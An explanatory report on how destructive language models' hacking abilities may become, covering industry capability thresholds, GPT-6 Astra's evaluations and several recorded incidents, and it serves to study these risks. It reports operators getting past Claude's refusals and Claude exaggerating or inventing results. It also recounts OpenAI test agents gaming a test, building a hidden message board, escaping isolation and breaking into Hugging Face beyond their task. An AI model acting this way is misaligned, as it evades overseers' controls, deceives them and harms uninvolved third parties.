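# Destructive cyber capabilities of coming language models, and what further fine-tuning adds to them

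## Background: language models, hacking and fine-tuning

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own, including working computer code. People use these models to write software, but a model that can follow what a program does can also look for places where the program does something its makers never intended. This skill is useful both to security teams, who can repair the flaws early, and to intruders, who can use them to break in. People disagree about how destructive intruders' use of models could become as the models improve, and about how much a model's hacking ability gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data or tasks).

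### How an intrusion unfolds

Breaking into an organisation's computers usually takes several steps, which specialists divide in different ways. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes four stages. The American non-profit MITRE lists fifteen goals in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of how attackers behave. Five stages are enough to follow most of the evidence on language models.

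An intruder begins by gathering information about the organisation, such as what systems it runs, who works there and what is visible from outside. The intruder then gets in, perhaps through a flaw in an internet-facing system or an employee who gives away a password. The compromised account often has few privileges, so the intruder next tries to gain more, ideally those of an administrator, who can change settings and read files that ordinary staff cannot. The intruder then moves through the network from machine to machine, looking for the attack's target. The last stage is achieving the attack's goal. Here MITRE distinguishes between "exfiltration", which is the theft of data, and "impact", where the attacker tries to "manipulate, interrupt, or destroy your systems and data".

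Destruction in the literal sense therefore comes last, and an intruder who gets stuck at an earlier stage never reaches it. Some attacks need no intrusion, such as flooding a website with connections until nobody else can reach it. Real intrusions are also less orderly than the list. NCSC notes that a persistent attacker may go through the stages repeatedly, probing for weaknesses, and attackers pursue some of MITRE's goals, such as staying hidden, alongside all the others.

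### Flaws, and practising on them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it was set up, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A factory password left unchanged on a router is a simple example. Official definitions are often broader. The entry *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, lists nearly twenty definitions, many of which cover weak procedures as well as faulty code. NCSC also includes features that work as designed but that an attacker can misuse, such as macros, the small programs that an office document can carry.

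An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability. Typing the factory password into the router's login page barely counts as one. Most exploits that matter are programs, and writing a reliable one can be much harder than noticing the flaw.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about. NIST's entry for *zero day attack* also covers hardware. Because no fix exists yet, even a careful organisation is exposed. NCSC wrote in 2016 that zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds, and that once one becomes public, attackers soon build reusable tools around it. Far less skilled people can then attack anyone who has not installed the fix.

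People practise these skills on puzzles called capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. The solver gets a description and usually some files, and has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A beginner's task might hide a sentence by shifting each letter three places along the alphabet. Organisers write tasks for every level, from school contests to professional ones.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which someone can try an attack from start to finish. It might imitate a company with a few office computers, a mail server and a payroll database, with the final flag inside the database. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a range with nine flags along the route, so that testers could see how far an attempt got.

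### How developers make a language model

A model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, describes the usual stages of training.

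In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and when a prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it. The result is a base model, which has learned a good deal about programming and security from the code and manuals in its training data but is better at continuing a document than at doing what a user asks.

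Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of good answers or successful attempts. For hacking, these could be written records of solved CTF tasks. The model learns to imitate the examples, so a person or another model must produce them first.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of from ready-made examples. It tries the task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure changes the weights to make the moves in high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can reflect what people prefer, as when a developer trains a chatbot to be pleasant and clear, or come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. If the score records only success or failure, the model learns nothing from a task it never solves. RL therefore tends to start from things the model already does occasionally,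 and it can be hard to tell afterwards whether training created a skill or made an unreliable one dependable.

Both methods also shape a model's behavior, including refusal, its trained habit of declining harmful requests. In *Path to Astra*, which covers the safeguards of a 2026 model, OpenAI describes training the model to refuse disallowed help with hacking, and applying stricter limits to accounts that the company rates as higher risk. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so fine-tuning that removes the habit may make the model far more useful to a criminal without teaching it anything about computers.

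### Why hacking suits automatic checking

A verifier is an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) explain that hacking often has a good verifier, unlike writing a moving poem or a wise business plan, because a successful attack gives the attacker new access or secret information. For a CTF task, the verifier only has to compare the submitted text with the flag and return 1 or 0. Wei and colleagues argue that this clear signal and the money to be made from hacking make it unusually well suited to improvement through repeated attempts, whether those attempts are used to train a model or just to attack the same target again.

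They acknowledge a limit to their argument. An attacker can retry some targets from the same starting point, such as a program copied to the attacker's own computer. Other targets change after failed attempts, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords, and an attacker may get only one serious attempt at them. Some parts of an intrusion also lack a clear check. An attacker who took a file can see that it worked, but can't simply look up whether a defender noticed. The case for strong verifiers is probably strongest for puzzles and single exploits, and weaker for long operations against a guarded network.

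### Agents, scaffolds and weights

On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the task is done or the allotted number of rounds runs out. The software that runs the loop is called the scaffold. It gives the model tools and memory and organizes its work, for instance by having it plan and break the task into parts. A test score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a better scaffold may raise the score without any change to the model's weights.

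Whoever holds a model's weights controls who can change them. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's computers, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, ban users and repair weaknesses, and can choose whether to sell fine-tuning as a service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model and train it further. AISI considers such models particularly hard to safeguard, because a user can switch off any monitoring that came with them, and the developer can no longer repair copies on other people's machines. Open weights matter a great deal for fine-tuning because hardly any attacker could pay to pretrain a leading model, but training a downloaded one further costs much less.

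### The two questions and the evidence for them

How destructive coming models could be depends on their skill at finding flaws, which targets they can break into, and how much of an attack they carry out themselves. A hardened target, meaning a system with strong and current protections such as a modern browser, is more difficult to attack than an old and neglected server. A model's use can range from assistance, in which a person plans and runs the attack, to automation, in which the model does. Developers try to define in advance the levels of capability that would concern them, called capability thresholds. For example, OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, though there are other routes to that rating.

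The effect of fine-tuning is the difference between what a model can do before and after it, and the model's earlier ability is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model solves a certain task in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Researchers call this figure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Now suppose fine-tuning raises the success rate of a single attempt to 88 per cent. That saves time and money, and it is a large gain against a target that allows only one try. But an attacker who could make twenty attempts and check which ones worked would have had nearly the same result from the original model. Getting a model to show the full ability it already has is called elicitation, and much of the disagreement about fine-tuning is over how much it does beyond that.

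The easiest evidence to gather comes from single tasks, mostly CTF tasks, because a program can grade them and the same set can be reused on each new model. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need, from under a year at apprentice level to more than ten years at expert level. Such tasks measure one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires chaining dozens of steps across many machines, as AISI notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). Bengio and colleagues warn that scores can be too high if the test questions were in the model's training data, and too low if testers fail to bring out what the model can do.

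Simulated networks, called ranges, test whether a model can chain the steps of an attack. In July 2026, AISI described its ranges as starting after the attacker has gained initial access to the network, and as having no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. An agent that completes such a range can take over a weakly guarded network once inside, but it may not be able to get in or go unnoticed. Failure is also hard to interpret, because an agent stuck at one step never attempts the later ones. AISI has sometimes scored each flag in isolation, which avoids this problem but no longer tests the whole chain.

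Testers can also try a model on real products under controlled conditions. The security company Irregular does this in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a study of an OpenAI model that also uses small self-contained tasks and full attack scenarios. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a model that succeeds has found a new flaw. In all of these designs, the model works without a person. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

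Recorded incidents are the only evidence involving real attackers and real victims. They show that someone has actually used a model in a certain way, which no test can do. But the record includes only what someone detected and chose to publish, often the company whose model the attackers used. Incidents also seldom show how well the same attackers would have done without the model. Trends are hard to interpret too, because a rise in recorded attacks may reflect help from AI or just better detection, according to Bengio and colleagues.

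In training experiments, researchers measure the effect of fine-tuning directly. They test a model, fine-tune it, and test it again on tasks it did not train on. The scaffold and the number of attempts have to stay the same, or they could account for some of the difference. It also helps a great deal to know how the original model does with more attempts or better tools. Researchers outside the large companies can mostly run these experiments only on open-weight models, often small ones. A large model may gain less from the same training because it has less left to learn, or more because it has more for the training to build on.

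## What counts as a destructive capability

Accounts of language models' cyber capabilities often fail to distinguish between finding a flaw, exploiting it, taking control of a system, and causing lasting damage. A model that can do one of these may fail at the next. Most published tests stop before the damage stage, so their results may not show whether a model can cause lasting damage.

### From a flaw to lasting damage

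Finding a flaw means showing that a program can misbehave, for instance by giving it a file that makes it crash. Many flaws give an attacker nothing more than that. *FrontierCyber*, Irregular's account of how it built the test suite of that name, gives some reasons. Customers may not run the faulty part of the program, an attacker may have no way to reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into anything useful.

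Exploiting a flaw means using it to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own code. The attacker may still be confined to one part of the system. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the model ran its own code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs in web pages. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which separates those programs from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, an attacker would need another flaw to escape it.

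Control means being able to use a system much as its owner or administrator could, and it can be partial. In the same assessment, Astra broke into a widely used database program and could run commands with that program's privileges. This gives an attacker the data the program can reach, but perhaps not control of the whole machine.

Lasting damage means harm to the people and things that depend on the system. Data may be permanently lost, an urgently needed service may stop, or equipment may break and hurt people.

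Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, ranks test outcomes on a similar scale, but puts stealing data and gaining privileges together at the top, as examples of an attacker's goal. When assessing destructive capability, it helps to separate the two, because an attacker can use extra privileges to cause damage, while theft may not damage the system at all.

Stealing data is not in itself a destructive attack. Suppose an intruder copies every patient record a hospital holds, then leaves. The patients have suffered serious and irreversible harm, but the hospital keeps working and loses no data. The intruder gained control of the systems but did not use it to damage them. If this attack counted as destructive, so would every serious crime involving a computer. The theft could still enable a destructive attack if the intruder found passwords among the records and used them to come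 back and wipe the servers.

Suppose a criminal with little skill buys a stolen password, logs in to a hospital's network, and scrambles its files with a ready-made program. Staff cancel operations and ambulances go elsewhere. The criminal found no flaw and wrote no exploit, but the attack is far more destructive than exploiting a browser in a laboratory. An even cruder attacker might flood the network with traffic without taking control of any computer. How long the outage lasts depends partly on the hospital, which may recover in a day if it has good backups, but even a short outage does lasting harm if a patient dies because of it.

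In Irregular's tests, Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. This is a small example of damage without control, since an attacker could delete an important message without taking over the phone.

Skill at finding and exploiting flaws is neither necessary nor sufficient for destruction. If attackers already have enough ways in, a model could become much better at finding flaws without making attacks much worse. It could also do more damage by helping more people carry out crude attacks, even if it finds no new flaws.

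### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A cyberattack that shut down one hospital would fall far below that. The framework's two cyber thresholds describe skills that OpenAI thinks could lead to harm on this scale, and a model can meet them without anyone showing that it could cause such harm.

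A model is rated High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways of doing so:

- automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets";
- automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, presumably those that an attacker could use in practice.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capabilities as those that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could introduce unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, the worry at the High level is more of the attacks that already happen.

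*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the High threshold is vague and requires automation, although models might strengthen human hackers enormously before they automate anything. The threshold may not strictly require automation, because OpenAI wrote "including by automating", which leaves room for other ways of removing a bottleneck. A model that only assists hackers could therefore qualify. But both of OpenAI's examples involve automation, and an evaluator would probably start by testing for those.

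A model reaches Critical if it can, "without human intervention", find zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write functional exploits of "all severity levels" for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

In the zero-day route, "functional" means that the exploit has to work, so a crash isn't enough. "All severity levels" is an odd phrase, but it presumably means that the model must manage the most severe exploits as well as minor ones. "Real-world" excludes puzzles with planted flaws, and "hardened" excludes the neglected servers that make up many victims' networks.

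"Many" has no specified number. Two products would seem too few, especially since success against a browser may be a poor guide to success against a phone or power station controllers, which have different protections. "Critical" is also ambiguous. It could mean software that a great many people depend on, such as a browser, or the machinery of essential services. OpenAI's description of the associated risk mentions military and industrial systems, which suggests the narrower meaning.

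Somebody has to set the goal and provide the tools, so "without human intervention" most naturally means that nobody then suggests where to look, supplies an idea or steers the model away from a dead end. When OpenAI explained the threshold more plainly in 2026, it wrote that the model works "without a person guiding each step", which is looser. If a researcher guided one step in five, the model could meet the plain version but not the formal one. The plain version also drops "critical" and "all severity levels". It is probably just a simplification, since OpenAI printed the formal wording alongside it, but many readers will have seen only the plain version.

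### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places a model at the critical level for cyber if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. In a hypothetical example, if a model raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1 to 2 per cent, the additional expected harm would be $1 billion a year.

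A model can meet this threshold without acting alone. Helping human attackers counts, and so would helping with crude attacks on hospitals if there were enough attacks. A test can't show by itself whether a model meets the threshold, because an estimate also needs assumptions about who would use the model, whom they would attack and how well the victims would cope. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a more manageable question, which is how far a model could reduce the cost of carrying out high-impact attacks.

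The company also sets an alert threshold slightly before the critical level, to allow for progress between assessments. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026, had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google's and OpenAI's scales measure different things, so this doesn't mean the model is weaker than an OpenAI model rated High.

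Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is harder to compare with OpenAI's clauses because it is structured differently, with sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But naming a risk is a weaker commitment than fixing the level at which a developer has to act, and the forum acknowledges that cyber thresholds are difficult to set and to test.

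OpenAI's thresholds describe skills and Google DeepMind's is a forecast, so neither company's thresholds measure damage done. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in a laboratory without having harmed anyone, and criminals could use a much weaker model in an attack that kills people.

The closest OpenAI comes to describing damage is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model. It lists three catastrophes for the safeguards to prevent:

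- an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely used system;
- disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure;
- a major break-in to international financial systems, with consequences in the billions of dollars.

Only the infrastructure case is described as destructive. The damage from a self-spreading exploit depends on the code it carries, and the financial break-in could involve only theft. For each case, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. This is close to Google DeepMind's question but differs from the test for the Critical threshold.

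### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. This was a precautionary judgement, which requires only that the tests so far leave the possibility open. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra does meet the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

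Part of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The model is given the faulty code, a short description and the fix, and has to build an exploit. Each attempt is checked automatically for sixteen achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A flaw counts in full if one of five attempts lets the attacker run any code they choose. Astra scored 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

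OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra may have seen these old flaws in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was working on and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI rebuilt the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra scored 39.0 per cent. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a footnote explains that a limit on the number of turns held the older model back. With fewer limits it reached 11.5 per cent, so the improvement is closer to threefold than sevenfold.

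The fall from 100 to 39 may overstate how much of the old score came from memory. Some of the new flaws may not let an attacker run code, so a perfect score may be impossible. The rebuilt test also includes official Chrome releases, whereas the original uses the engine outside a full browser. The scoring seems to differ as well. Thirty-nine per cent of 20 flaws is 7.8, which can't be a count of flaws exploited at least once, so the new score is probably an average over repeated attempts. An average will usually be lower than a best-of-five score for the same model.

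Both versions start from a known flaw, so they mainly test exploitation, whereas the zero-day route also requires finding the flaw. While working on the rebuilt set, however, Astra found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI also has an internal test with 22 targets modelled on software the company uses. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days. Astra broke into 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one.

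The expert-led tests match the threshold's wording most closely. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Security experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer knowledge or ideas or influence where the model looked.

Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The adapted attack let an attacker run commands on a user's computer, outside the browser's sandbox, once the user opened a web page. Astra also attacked the core of a hardened operating system and went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control in less than 12 hours. To use this second attack,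 an attacker would already have to be able to run programs on the machine.

The experts' request gave the model a corrected goal but no hint about how to reach it, and an attacker could have named the official release from the start. On a strict reading, the request could still be counted as human intervention, because a person noticed that the first success fell short. Checking whether an attack works on the real target is part of the job, and in this test people did some of that checking.

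Astra managed three of the four achievements against two well-protected products: it found flaws, exploited them and gained control. Nobody tested whether it could use that control to cause damage. OpenAI's case rests mainly on the zero-day route. Evidence for the whole-attack route came later, when Astra took over a hardened simulated network in AISI's tests, though the network had no active defenders.

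### Irregular's assessment and the meaning of "hardened"

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber's 226 challenges. In each one, the model must achieve a goal on a real system, such as reading a protected file, and recover a flag as proof. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from factors such as how strong the protections are and how thoroughly others have already searched the code.

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
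|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy, so the difficulty predictions are evidently rough. Irregular advises reading results across the whole suite because the prediction for a single challenge can be wrong.

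There were also only seven Elite challenges. A model with an independent one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6 per cent of the time, since (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06. Astra's score of zero is fairly good evidence that it can't solve such challenges routinely, but weak evidence that it could never solve one.

In Irregular's other suites, Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On small tasks, it succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in vulnerability research and exploitation. On evasion, or avoiding detection, it scored 52 per cent, almost the same as the older model's 51. An attacker who wants to do damage often has to stay unnoticed until the end, so the lack of progress on evasion may matter more than its small place in the results suggests.

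Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular carried out this assessment with OpenAI, and it works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). OpenAI published the finding about fully hardened targets in its system card, a few paragraphs below its account of breaking a hardened browser.

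The two judgements may conflict, depending on what Irregular means by "fully" hardened. The browser in Irregular's own test had its sandbox switched off, so it plainly didn't qualify. The browser OpenAI tested was an official release with its protections in place, and it is hard to see what more a browser would need to qualify. If Irregular would count it as fully hardened, the difference probably comes from effort. OpenAI let Astra work on that one product for 41 hours, with web access and dozens of helpers, whereas Irregular fixes the budget for each run in advance and tested without public internet access. If Irregular wouldn't count it, OpenAI is using "hardened" for a wider class of systems. Both companies withhold details of their targets because the flaws may still be open, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

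Both findings can be true, since Astra can break at least some well-protected products when given enough time and resources, but it failed against the best-protected targets in a broader set of tests. The case for the Critical rating is weakest on the word "many" in its definition. OpenAI describes two expert-led successes in detail. Irregular's results add a database and a phone but, by its own account, no fully hardened target. Someone who reads the definition literally could reasonably find the published evidence too thin. In favour of the rating, OpenAI points out that its tests give only a lower bound, since longer runs, better scaffolds or further fine-tuning could bring out more. Because the threshold is meant to trigger precautions, that is a good reason not to wait for many successful attacks before applying it.

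## Assisting hackers and automating attacks

Criminals' use of AI in hacking ranges from asking a model to translate an email to telling an agent to rob a company. The second takes far less of the criminal's time and possibly far less skill. Most recorded cases fall between the two, and looking at whether the criminal or the AI does each of the main jobs in an attack helps to place them.

### Five jobs in an attack

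An attack requires someone or something to choose the target, plan the attack, carry out the steps, recover when a step fails, and decide when to stop. In pure assistance, a person does all five tasks and consults a model about some of them. An attack is more automated if the model carries out the steps itself, and more so if it also recovers from failures and makes the plan. In the most automated cases, a person supplies only a broad goal, such as making money, or the model attacks without anyone wanting it to.

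Hackers automated attacks before language models existed. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can select its targets and carry out every step without human help. But it follows a plan its programmer fixed in advance, so an obstacle the programmer didn't expect will usually stop it. Language models mostly add the ability to plan an attack and to recover when a step fails.

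If a model carries out the steps of an attack, a skilled hacker can attack more victims. If it also recovers from failures, someone who couldn't have interpreted an error message may be able to attack too. The choice of target determines who gets hurt, and choosing well may require knowledge that is hard to get from inside a network. An unsupervised agent that doesn't stop at the right point can cause damage that nobody wanted.

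A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold without choosing its own victims, because the threshold allows a person to set a high-level goal. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) goes further, warning that AI systems able to automate campaigns lasting months could arrive within years. The automated intrusions described below lasted days.

### Models as helpers

In 2023 and 2024, most discussion of AI and hacking was about how AI might assist hackers. OpenAI and Microsoft reported in February 2024 that state-backed hackers had used chatbots to look things up, translate documents and find errors in code. OpenAI judged that GPT-4, its best model at the time, gave them only limited, incremental help beyond what ordinary tools offered. In the same month, the Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) broke down the question of whether generative AI can help hackers by phase of attack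 and type of attacker. This is sensible because the same help is more useful to some attackers than others. Help with writing fluent English, for example, might greatly improve a fraudster's emails but be useless to a spy agency with its own translators.

Some researchers were already testing models as agents. In April 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave a GPT-4 agent fifteen known flaws to exploit. It exploited 87 per cent of them when given the public description of each flaw, and 7 per cent without it. The agent carried out the steps, but people had chosen the targets and, by describing the flaws, had done much of the planning.

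Criminals soon used agents too. In a case that Anthropic identified in June 2025, an attacker who already had remote access used the company's model Claude in real intrusions. People still directed the work, but they did much less in a campaign that Anthropic found a few months later.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main source on this case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded, and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

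The operators had built a framework around Claude that divided an attack into small tasks, tracked progress and moved the work from one phase to the next. Once they had also got past Claude's refusals, Claude explored the targets' systems, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from exploring systems to breaking into them, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take.

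Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently, based on the speed, number and pattern of its requests. Such a percentage is a poor measure of automation, partly because it depends on what one counts. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator's share of the time was between 1 and 14 per cent. The operator's share of individual actions would be far smaller, since Claude made several requests a second at its busiest. Neither count includes the time people spent building the framework.

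A more serious problem is that a percentage gives every hour of work equal weight. Suppose an intrusion takes an expert 100 hours. If a model takes over 80 of them, the expert can carry out five intrusions in the time that one used to take. If it takes over 90, the expert can carry out ten, and if it takes over 99, a hundred. So even for an expert, a small change in the percentage can make a large difference to the number of intrusions they can carry out.

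If a model does 90 of the 100 hours of work in an attack, whether a novice can do the rest depends on what the remaining ten hours involve. If the novice only has to press "approve" now and then, the model has created a new attacker. But if someone has to judge which of the model's findings are real, the novice may get nowhere, and the model has only made existing experts more productive.

Some of the remaining work in this campaign does seem to have been hard. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic writes that the attackers had to validate everything carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Yet two to ten minutes is not long for careful validation. Most of the errors may have been easy to spot, or the examples may leave out some of the checking.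 How hard the checking was matters a lot for Anthropic's other conclusion, that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this one.

The known damage was theft, and Anthropic reports no destruction. It did find signs that the operators passed their access to other teams, who could in principle have used it for anything. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) overstated the automation by calling the campaign "fully automated", since Anthropic described the attack as "largely executed without human intervention". Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* more accurately describes a model running most of an intrusion for a state-backed operator.

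### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and recover a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research.

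The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited that way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents found that they could leave each other messages in an internal service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 of them used this improvised message board during the period METR studied, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some became coordinators. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others.

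According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used a zero-day in the same internal service to reach the internet. There they found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrative control in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

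The agents were looking for help with their test. OpenAI writes that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to generate the flags, but expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated and passed without the attack by submitting generated flags.

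The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined in anyway, because it seemed useful to the other agents' research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". They didn't decide to stop. Many of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day.

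Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew whose models were responsible, describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but it found no evidence that the intruders had altered public models or datasets. As in the 2025 campaign, nobody reported lasting damage to the victim's systems. However, the agents had already caused a minor outage of one of OpenAI's own services on 4 July by using it too heavily, which shows that an agent can do damage without aiming to.

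This case is hard to place because discussions of automation usually assume that a malicious person has handed work to a machine, and here there was no such person. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. People built the test, supplied the tools, set the original goal and trained the model to be persistent, but the agents chose the victim, made the plan, carried it out and found ways around obstacles. Judged by who did the work, this is the most automated of the three main cases.

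In this case OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, and the agents picked a victim that had no part in the test, so access given by researchers is a poor explanation of what happened. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* offers that explanation for the summer's incidents. It argues that no model decided by itself to attack random targets, and that researchers had given the models tools, internet access or vulnerable systems. The target in this case was indeed not random.

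It is less clear how much we can learn from the case about malicious hacking. The agents ran on a model that criminals couldn't buy, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, far more than most criminals could afford to run. On the other hand, nobody was helping the agents, and they spent much of their effort on a pointless attempt to cheat on a test. An attacker with the same model and a definite aim would probably waste less effort.

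Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet.

### The attacks on Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream announced that AI agents had broken into the systems of an unnamed Asian government. The Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the next day that it had detected attacks involving AI agents in July.

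Dream says it recovered the agents' entire workspace, about 1,400 files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes the company's findings in detail. Up to eight agents worked in parallel, in twelve waves over about four days. They mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employees' accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Between waves, the system searched for new techniques suited to its targets and changed its approach without a person directing the next move.

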